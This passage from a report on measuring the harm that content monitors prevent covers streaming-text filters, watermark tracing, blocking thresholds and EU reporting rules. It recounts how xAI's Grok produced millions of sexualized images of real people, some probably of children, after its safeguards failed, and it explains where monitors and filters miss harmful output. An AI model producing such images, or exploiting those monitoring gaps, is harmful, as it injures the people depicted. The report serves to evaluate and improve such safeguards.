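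Some developers apparently cannot provide a breakdown of the harmful content their systems generate. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes an investigation of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Commissioner asked for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes that Grok had made of adults and of minors. xAI replied that it had no reliable way to provide one for the standalone Grok app and website.

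### How delay differs between AI monitors

A filter that checks a finished picture before anyone sees it has no detection delay, so only its misses matter. But each miss is harder to undo than on a social network, because the developer cannot delete a picture once the user has saved it, and improving the filter later only helps with new pictures.

For streamed text, an evaluator can measure the delay in words or tokens already shown. The monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues built needed to see 18% of a reply's tokens on average, so the user would already have about 90 tokens of a 500-token reply. Stopping the reply there would withhold 82% of the text, but the share of harm prevented could be higher or lower, because an insult may be complete after one sentence, while a set of instructions may be useless without its last step.

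An operator can shorten this delay by showing text slightly late. If the monitor recognizes harm L words after it begins, and the product holds back the latest b words, the user sees this many harmful words:

Harmful words shown = L − b, or zero if b is larger than L

Suppose a reply turns harmful at word 40 and the monitor stops it at word 70. Without a buffer, the user sees 30 harmful words. A 20-word buffer reduces that to 10 but delays the reply by two seconds at ten words a second. Evaluations that count any stop as a catch, as *HaloGuard 2.0* does, cannot measure this reduction. An evaluator should record how much harmful text each user saw before the stop.

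A deployment monitor that reviews conversations after they end can prevent only the outputs an account would have produced later, so its value depends on how quickly the user works. Suppose a user would make 300 harmful images at a steady rate over 30 days. Suspending the account after three days prevents 90% of them, and suspending it after 15 days prevents half. If the user makes all 300 in one evening, a review the next morning prevents none, even though the monitor correctly identifies the account.

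Figures for this delay are scarce. OpenAI doesn't state in either of its image cards how long its reviews for biological misuse take. A regulator can ask for such figures. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the social network X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly. Those targets cover posts in general, not AI outputs, and measure time from the user's report instead of from publication.

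The best-documented delay is for a fix to a whole product. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they learned on December 28, 2025 that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. They introduced the main technical measures 11 days later, on January 8, and extended them on January 14, 17 days after learning of the problem.

| Type of monitor | Typical delay | What it can still prevent |
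|---|---|---|
| Filter on finished images or complete replies | None for the user who would have seen the output | All the harm from what it catches |
| Filter on streamed text | The words shown before the stop | Harm from the rest of the reply |
| Review of accounts after release | Often unpublished | Later outputs from the same account |
| Change to the product after an incident | 11 to 17 days for Grok | Later outputs from all users |

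### What a developer cannot see after release

Until OpenAI withdrew it in April 2026, Sora was an exception, because the company ran both the video generator and a social feed for the results. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), automated systems scanned everything in the feed, human reviewers concentrated on the harms with the highest impact, and users could report any video. Like any social network, OpenAI could have measured prevalence inside the app by sampling views, but it could not do this for videos that people downloaded and posted elsewhere.

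Provenance marks make some of this later spread visible. OpenAI's images carry C2PA metadata, which records in a standard format where a file came from. A screenshot loses this metadata, so OpenAI also adds SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to the picture itself. For Sora, OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace an image or soundtrack back to a Sora video.

With these tools, a developer can tell that a picture came from its model, but not whether it is harmful or how many people have seen it. For that, it needs help from the platforms. Suppose a platform draws a million views at random and finds that 60 were of harmful images carrying the developer's watermark. If software can still read the watermark in 75% of copies, the true number in the sample is about 80. On a platform with 10 billion views a day, that would be about 800,000 daily views of harmful images from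 this developer.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the 75% figure, which is close to the best result that Kazempourradi and colleagues got on altered images but may not hold for a particular watermark or platform. The developer could measure the rate by posting harmless marked images, having other people copy and repost them, and checking what share of the copies the software still recognizes.

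Once someone finds a harmful image, the developer can share its hash with platforms, which can then count the views of copies they find. Many of these images are first found through reports from platforms and users, but those reports come mostly from places where people are inclined to report. The developer may never learn of an abusive image passed around a private group.

Outside researchers can search public posts at random if the platform lets them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, from researching AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

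### Counting the Grok images

Grok's images were unusually easy to count because many were public. Since spring 2025, X users could tag the @Grok account in a thread and ask it to edit a picture, and the account posted the result as a reply. In late December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. Requests rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

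*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The investigation used data from an analytics company.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million Grok images posted on X over 11 days from December 29. An AI tool then classified the sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An image counted as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports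 that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

Sampling error could shift the larger figure by only about 30,000 images either way. For images of children, it gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the tool wrongly labeled even 1 image in 1,000 as showing a sexualized child, those errors would account for 20 of the 101 images.

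The definition of what was counted is a bigger problem for the total. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell whether an image was an altered photo of a real person or showed an invented one, or whether anyone had consented. Its estimate of 3 million covers all sexualized images, so the number made of real people without their consent must be lower.

Conger and colleagues ran a sample of 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. CCDH's figure is probably higher largely because it also counted images of men and children.

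| Count by | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% of images, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, about 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

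The AI Forensics figure comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which used a Google model to describe the images and checked 100 of them by hand. Its sample was not exhaustive and mostly covers the days before the surge. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by Oh, an independent researcher, which amounts to about 160,000 images a day. The *Times* estimate averages 200,000 a day, and CCDH's averages 270,000. According to TechSpot, Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualized, the highest share of the four counts. The shares differ by a factor of two, but any of them shows that Grok's safeguards had failed on a very common kind of request.

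Official bodies have added little to the available figures. The Canadian commissioner concluded in June 2026 that the companies' safeguards and initial response had been insufficient, but took no position on the exact volume. X said its changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", and the commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. X also said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. An evaluator who relied on such removals would not know that the problem involved millions of images.

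In the UK, Ofcom's investigation of X entered its decision phase in October. That month, The News International wrote that Grok was still making sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. It cited "investigative findings" in a Reuters report but did not say whose findings they were. The European Commission had not announced a decision by early December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok.

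### What earlier action would have averted

The companies say they started their crisis protocol on December 28. Suppose they had introduced the January 8 measures by the start of December 31, just before the surge. To estimate how many images this would have prevented, we need to know how many Grok made in the next nine days and what share of them the measures would have stopped.

Applying the two percentages to the 4.4 million images from those days gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or 2.9 million of anyone. The share stopped is harder to estimate. X's claim suggests about half. AI Forensics later found that people in minimal attire appeared in close to 10% of sampled images by January 13–14, down from 53%, a fall of about four-fifths.

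| | If the measures stopped half | If they stopped four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images of women | 0.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Sexualized images of anyone | 1.4 million | 2.3 million |

Each day of earlier action would therefore have prevented roughly 100,000 to 250,000 images. This estimate assumes the images were spread evenly over the nine days, which they surely were not.

Two things could raise the estimate. On January 8, X also limited the account's image generation to paying users, which Conger and colleagues report significantly reduced the number of images, so the total may have fallen by more than the share did. People also got the idea from one another's public requests, and the number of images rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next. A filter that blocked the early images might therefore have prevented many of the later ones.

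Other factors could lower it. Interest might have faded by mid-January anyway, in which case the measures caused less of the fall. Users might also have moved to Grok's own app and website. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had extended the measures to both on January 14, but Conger and colleagues wrote on January 22 that the restrictions did not cover the app or website and that people could still make sexual images there in private.

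Accounts of the X restrictions differ as well. The companies say that on January 8 they limited image generation to paying users and blocked the @Grok account from producing sexualized deepfakes. Press reports describe only the limit to paying users at that point, which Engadget dates to January 9, and say the block on undressing real people came about five days later. If the press reports are right, the early measures were weaker than those assumed in the table.

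Deleting the images afterwards was a poor substitute for blocking them. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still available on X on January 15, at least a week after Grok had made them. Even where X had removed the post, people could still reach the image through its direct link. Counting deleted posts would give X a recall of 71% for the most serious material, even though some images from those posts were still online.

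### Counting people as well as views

No public source gives view counts for the Grok images, but views alone would misstate this harm anyway. Bouchaud found public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. A picture of an ordinary person posted as a reply may have a small audience, but that audience can include friends, classmates and colleagues. In one thread Bouchaud describes, a teenager shared a photo and users sexualized it in the replies.

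The same pattern appears on the message board 4chan, where *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 requests for fake sexual images. About 75% targeted people who were not celebrities. Only 23% of all requests got a matching response, because another user had to be willing to make the picture. Grok needed no volunteer, which helps explain how it produced so many images in so few days.

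Suppose an image generator makes one sexual image of each of 1,000 ordinary people and one of a celebrity. The ordinary people's images get 50 views each, and the celebrity's gets a million. A filter that blocks only images of celebrities prevents 95% of the views but protects one person in 1,001. A filter that blocks every image except the celebrity's prevents 5% of the views and protects the other 1,000 people. If being depicted at all is as harmful as 1,000 views, the two filters prevent about the same amount of harm.

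Intimate images cause a large fixed harm that doesn't depend on the number of views, and this harm occurs once per person depicted rather than once per image. A tenth image of the same woman adds to the harm, but probably less than a first image of another woman. An evaluator therefore needs to count the people depicted, the images and the views.

Nobody has published the first of these for Grok. Conger and colleagues mention that the website MrDeepfakes once held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show around 160,000 women, compared with 900,000 at two images per person. A developer could count the different original photos users had asked its model to alter, which would narrow this range without identifying anyone.

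The number of people affected also depends on how many users misuse a product at once, which companies can overlook when they assess risk. According to the Canadian commissioner, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as low risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might make them.

### Where spread matters little

Dangerous instructions can do all their harm through one user who never shares them. The harm then depends on who the user is, how severe the result could be and how much the output adds to what the user could have done without it, so views and cascades are irrelevant.

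OpenAI tested the last of these for Images 2.0. It prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert assessed them and judged a limited number accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then built a set of 772 such images to test its filter. OpenAI says the filter's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters for biological risks, but the card gives neither number.

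Recall is not enough to determine how much harm a filter prevents, because it counts each output separately, while a user may need several to complete a task. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, each requiring ten answers, and two filters that each catch 90 of the 100 answers. Filter A misses one answer for every task, so a user can't complete any of them. Filter B's ten misses are all for the same task, so a user can complete that one.

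| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks a user can complete, if all ten answers are necessary | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks a user can complete, if the missed answer is the only hard part | 10 | 1 |

An evaluator should test whole tasks and report how many a user could complete with the filter, without it, and with only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The test should allow several attempts per task, because each attempt raises the chance that something gets through. Experts have to decide which answers supply the hard part of a task.

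For a deployment monitor, the corresponding measure is how much help each user received before the developer stopped them. Suppose a monitor eventually finds 95% of the accounts that seek help with a weapon, but typically after the user has received everything needed. Despite its 95% recall by account, it prevents almost nothing except later requests. A monitor that finds only 60% of the accounts, but after the first or second answer, would prevent far more. A developer can measure this from its own records, without data on views or copies, by having experts mark the point in each conversation where the user had received substantial help.

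## What a harm-weighted evaluation should report

An evaluation should let readers judge how much harm a monitor prevented, how uncertain that estimate is, and how much harmless content the monitor blocked. The eight criteria below are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Recall and precision, on a sample that resembles real traffic. These measures are the quickest way to find out what kinds of items a monitor misses. They give no information about reach or delay, and the sample goes out of date as people learn what the monitor blocks.

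2. The full distribution of detection delay, measured from release. An operator could publish the share of items it acted on within 10 minutes, an hour, a day and a week. TSPA calls the time from upload to decision "time to action" and considers it useful for measuring potential harm, but notes that platforms have less control over it because it often depends on how promptly users report. Fast action on thousands of obscure posts can also hide slow action on a popular one, so the operator should publish a version weighted by views too.

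3. The harm-prevented share, with its baseline and range. Only this figure directly answers how much harm the monitor prevented. It is also the easiest to inflate, since it depends on a forecast of what the blocked items would have done. The evaluator should state the harm function and which other safeguards the baseline includes.

4. The prevalence of what got through. This comes from views that actually happened, so it provides a check on the forecast. If an operator's harm-prevented share rises from one year to the next but prevalence doesn't fall, either people are posting more harmful content or the forecast has become too generous. Prevalence is a poor measure of very rare harms.

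5. A separate account of the largest cases. For each of the 20 or so most viewed harmful items, the operator should record when it appeared, who or what detected it, when the operator acted and how many views it had by then. Averages describe such a small group badly. A list of this kind contains only failures, however, so it should also include blocked items that the operator expected to spread widely.

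6. Results for each severity class, not only a total. A total can look good when the monitor fails on the worst content. If the classes are too narrow, each contains so few items that its results are mostly chance.

7. Wrongly blocked content, both counted and weighted by reach. Precision gives a harmless post with ten readers the same weight as one with a million. But reach is not the same as value, since a flood warning for 50 neighbors may matter more than a joke with 50,000 views. For anything blocked before release, the operator also has to forecast the reach.

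8. Copies and replacement. The operator should report results for each case as well as each file, and give a low and a high estimate of how much averted harm substitutes bring back. Nobody can follow most users to other platforms, so the high estimate will often be a guess.

### Three monitors compared

The example platform has 990 harmful items that would each get 100 views and 10 that would each get 100,000. Monitors Y and Z, introduced with the harm-prevented formula, both act when 30% of the harm is still to come. Y catches most items but only half of the large ones, and Z catches half of the items, including all of the large ones. Monitor X blocks items before release and has an 80% chance of catching each one, whatever its size.

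For the other criteria, suppose that content on the platform gets a billion views in total. X wrongly blocks 200 harmless posts that would have had 500 views each. Y wrongly removes 105 that would have had 100 views each, and Z wrongly removes 20 that would have had 100,000 views each. Y and Z remove harmless posts at the same stage as harmful ones, so those posts lose only the last 30% of their views. X's results are averages over many repetitions.

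| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Harm still to come when the monitor acts | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Harm-prevented share | 80% | 16% | 29% |
| Prevalence (0.110% without a monitor) | 0.022% | 0.092% | 0.078% |
| Views that the ten large items still got | 200,000 | 850,000 | 700,000 |
| Views that harmless posts lost | 100,000 | 3,150 | 600,000 |
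| Harm-prevented share if substitutes replace a fifth | 64% | 13% | 23% |

The monitors rank Y, X, Z by recall and X, Z, Y by harm prevented. Z has the highest precision, but harmless posts lose six times as many views under Z as under X because Z's few mistakes are all on popular posts.

X would fall behind Z by chance only if it caught two or fewer of the ten large items, which has a probability of about 1 in 13,000. Replacement could matter more, since someone whose upload fails knows immediately and can try again. If substitutes replaced a fifth of the harm that Z averts, Z would come out ahead only if they also replaced more than 71% of the harm that X averts.

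X also does better if we replace views with any of the other harm functions considered earlier. It prevents 80% of the harm on average under each of them, because it acts before any harm has happened and its misses are unrelated to size.

The table has no row for severity because the example doesn't specify what the items are. Y misses 50 of the 990 small items. If those 50 were the platform's only violent threats, Y would catch none of them and still have 94.5% recall overall.

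The order also depends on how early Y and Z act:

| Harm still to come when Y and Z act | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 10% | X, Z, Y |
| 30% | 80% | 16% | 29% | X, Z, Y |
| 60% | 80% | 32% | 57% | X, Z, Y |
| 84% | 80% | 45% | 80% | X and Z about equal |
| 100% | 80% | 54% | 95% | Z, X, Y |

Y can never match X, because the items Y catches account for only 54% of the harm. Z matches X if it acts while 84% of the harm is still to come. If the items spread like the Facebook posts whose engagement curve we used for removal deadlines, Z must act within about 20 minutes to do this, and only 30% of the harm is still to come after 11 or 12 hours. Y would overtake Z if Y cut its delay to about two and a half hours and Z's delay stayed the same.

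### Setting a blocking threshold

An operator has to decide how sure it must be before it blocks something. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, B the harm that blocking it would avert if it is harmful, and C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Blocking is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the people who set the policy decide that preventing one harmful view is worth losing four harmless ones. For an item with V further views, the benefit of blocking it if it is harmful (B) is 4V, and the loss from blocking it if it is harmless (C) is V. The operator should therefore block the item if the probability that it is harmful (p) is above 20%. This threshold is the same for any V because B and C both grow in proportion to views. In that case, an item's popularity is a good reason to review it sooner, but not to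 block it on weaker evidence.

The threshold should be lower for more severe harms. If preventing one view of a violent threat is worth losing 50 harmless views, it falls to 2%. TSPA similarly argues that when a miss could lead to serious physical harm, it may be worth accepting several false positives for every false negative.

Popularity matters again if part of the harm from a wrongful removal is fixed. Suppose wrongly removing a post also does its author as much harm as losing 1,000 views, for instance through the time an appeal takes. The threshold is then 73% for a post with 100 further views and 20% for one with 100,000. When the harm from the content itself has a large fixed part, as with an intimate image that nobody has seen yet, the threshold is instead lowest for images with small audiences, because blocking the image prevents the fixed harm even if few people would have seen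 it.

Replacement raises the threshold because blocking averts less harm. If substitutes bring back half of the averted harm, B falls to 2V and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

This formula requires actual probabilities, which a classifier's scores often aren't, so the operator should check that about a fifth of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. The 20% threshold is the probability of harm for a borderline item, not the average across all blocked items. Most blocked items will be well above 20%, so an operator who lowered the threshold until overall precision was 20% would block far too much.

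### Slowing distribution pending review

A platform can limit an item's spread until somebody has reviewed it, instead of blocking it or leaving it alone. Whether this works better than immediate removal depends on how sure the platform is and how long the review takes.

Suppose half of a post's further views would come during the review, and slowing the post prevents 90% of those. If reviewers find the post harmful and remove it, only 5% of its further views will have happened. If they find it harmless and restore normal distribution, it will have lost 45% of its further views instead of all of them. With the same 4-to-1 weights and reviewers who make no mistakes, slowing is better than immediate removal when p is below 73%. Below 20%, the platform should let the post spread normally during the review.

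| Share of further views that would come during review | Spread normally | Slow | Remove at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | p below 20% | 20–96% | Above 96% |
| 50% | p below 20% | 20–73% | Above 73% |
| 100% | p below 20% | Never best | Above 20% |

When review is quick, slowing is the best choice for a wide range of posts. In the last row, the review comes after everyone would have seen the post, so slowing cuts its audience by 90% without the platform ever deciding whether it is harmful. A platform with a long review backlog should therefore not count slowing as a cautious alternative to removal.

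The platform could also hide the post completely during the review and restore it if it turns out to be harmless. In this simple model, hiding is better than partial slowing for every post above 20%, because the extra views it prevents would do more harm than good on average. Slowing can be justified only by things the model leaves out. For example, a post about an ongoing emergency may lose its value within an hour, and followers who look for a slowed post can still find it.

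In the UK, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed that platforms stop recommending material that shows signs of being illegal until someone has reviewed it. The proposal covered all users and cited the riots that followed the 2024 Southport murders, when illegal content spread quickly. On November 16, 2026, the government laid amended codes of practice before Parliament. Murray (2026), the minister responsible, says in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that the codes will keep suspected illegal content out of recommender feeds while platforms assess it, but only for children. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot apply before mid-January 2027.

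Since November 2, 2026, Ofcom's codes have included a related measure from the same 2025 proposals, on crisis response, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The platforms it covers should have a written protocol for crises, meaning serious threats to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content. This could help with the largest cases, but platforms don't have to publish their protocols, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a platform followed its own.

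Stopping recommendations slows a post only to the extent that its views come from recommendations. If 70% of a post's views during review would have come from recommendations, the measure prevents up to 70% of those views, and the rest still come through followers, searches and links. Neither Ofcom in its announcement nor Murray in the statement to Parliament estimates how many views the measure would prevent.

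A platform could measure the effect of slowing posts with a randomized trial. It would slow a random half of the posts near the 20% threshold while they wait for review and leave the rest alone. Once reviewers had judged all the posts, the platform could compare how many views the harmful and harmless ones got in each group. Near the threshold, slowing a post is expected to do about as much good as harm, so the trial would not knowingly expose users to much extra harm. The platform should not include clearly dangerous posts in the trial.

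### Objections to weighting by harm

Nobody can observe the baseline, so the harm-prevented share should be reported as a range. TSPA describes two ways to estimate the views an item would have received. One is to forecast them from historical data, but forecasts can be "volatile and inaccurate." The other is to rerun the platform's ranking system as if moderation had not happened and record what it would have shown people. This is often more accurate, but it is complex and expensive. A rerun also can't show how people would have responded to posts they never saw, so it may miss reshares.

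An evaluator can often rank two monitors even when the estimates of harm prevented are very rough. In the example, suppose the ten large items would have had only 50,000 views each, half the forecast. Z then prevents 27% of the harm instead of 29%, and Y prevents 17% instead of 16%. Y would prevent more harm than Z only if the large items got fewer than 9,000 views each, less than a tenth of the forecast.

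A second common objection is that severity weights are open to dispute. Ordinary recall has the same problem because it weights all items equally, so an insult counts as much as a death threat. Few people would defend that choice. Besides publishing separate results for each class, the evaluator can calculate the weight at which the preferred monitor changes. Suppose one monitor prevents 10,000 more views of spam than its rival, and the rival prevents 100 more views of threats. The rival is better if a view of a threat is more than 100 times as bad as a view of spam. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 100.

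People can also manipulate predicted spread. Someone who knows that a platform reviews popular posts first could divide an audience of 100,000 among 1,000 posts with 100 views each. Grouping copies into one case helps if the platform recognizes them. An author's opponents could buy fake shares to push a harmless post up the review queue or get the platform to slow its spread. Reviewing a random sample of posts with low predicted reach and leaving suspicious accounts out of the forecast would make both tactics less effective, though people would presumably look for others.

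Platforms have an incentive to manipulate the forecast of how many views removed posts would have received. Suppose people saw harmful content a million times and, by an honest forecast, removals prevented another million views. The harm-prevented share is 50%. If the platform doubles its forecast, the share rises to 67% without any change in what users saw. An outside evaluator should fix the forecasting method in advance and test it on posts that stayed up. These should include some harmful posts that reviewers checked and wrongly left up, since harmless posts may spread differently.

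Reviewing posts in order of predicted views also subjects popular speakers, including journalists and politicians, to more scrutiny. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the harmless posts they check. An author who has 100 harmless posts reviewed has a 63% chance of losing at least one, while an author who has one reviewed has a 1% chance. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer before it removes a post with a large audience, and by publishing error rates for each range of audience size. It should also avoid blocking popular posts on weaker evidence, except where fixed costs justify it. People with large audiences will still be checked more often for the same behavior, which is somewhat unfair. That may be acceptable when their mistakes reach more people, but the operator should defend the policy openly.

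Accuracy is cheaper to measure and easier to compare than harm-weighted measures. Recall and precision work well for choosing between two versions of a classifier, because an engineering team can run both on the same labeled items in minutes. Estimating recall in real use is more expensive, but if the operator looks for misses in a random sample of views and records each item's view count, the same labels give both prevalence and recall. Operators can calculate detection delay from logs that platforms already keep. TSPA says time-based measures require no extra reviews, while prevalence is a "premium metric" that is powerful but expensive. A small operator could reasonably start with recall, precision, delay and the largest cases, and add prevalence when it can afford the labels.

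TSPA warns that platforms use the same names for different measures, so accuracy is harder to compare across platforms than it looks. In the EU's first standardized reports, Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had near-zero recall for users' content but near-perfect recall for ads, and that many platforms left out the breakdown by language that the rules require. Readers can't learn much from differences between such figures until the platforms measure the same thing.

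### What EU reports now require

Since July 2025, the Digital Services Act has required platforms operating in the EU to collect data for a common reporting template. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* examines these rules in detail because they are the most developed and other governments are likely to copy them. The table compares the rules with the eight criteria.

| Proposed criterion | EU requirement |
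|---|---|
| Recall and precision on realistic traffic | Accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, for each moderation system. Very large platforms also report by language. Platforms choose the sample and describe their method. |
| Delay from release | Median hours from receiving a notice to acting on it |
| Harm-prevented share | None |
| Prevalence | A measure of exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, in a free-text field |
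| Largest cases | None, but platforms give average views before action where applicable |
| Results by severity class | Counts of notices and actions by category of content, but no severity ranking |
| Wrongly blocked content | Precision and the number of decisions reversed after complaints, but not lost views |
| Copies and replacement | None |

The rules on delay leave out the time before a notice, and the European Commission also lets platforms exclude notices that they decided not to act on. The template has no field for delay when a platform finds content by itself, so a platform whose software found every harmful post after a week could complete it without reporting any delay.

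Suppose Monitors X, Y and Z each worked on a separate platform and found everything they caught without notices. Their EU reports would show recall of 0.80, 0.945 and 0.50, and precision of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96. Average views before action would be zero for X, about 440 for Y and about 1,470 for Z. Y would look more than three times as good as Z on this measure, although Z prevents almost twice as much harm. Z's average is higher because Z catches all ten large items, while Y's average leaves out the five that Y misses.

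The exposure figure would rank the three correctly if each platform reported it as a share of views, as the European Commission suggests. X would report 0.022%, Z 0.078% and Y 0.092%. Real platforms have different users and content, so this figure alone would not show which monitor worked best. It would be more useful in the quantitative part of the template, where software could read it and regulators could require a confidence interval.

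Platforms can publish more under the current rules. The European Commission encourages them to break their figures down further and to attach a document explaining their methods. A platform could use that document to report the time between publication and action, the views its largest cases received before action, and the views that wrongly removed posts lost.
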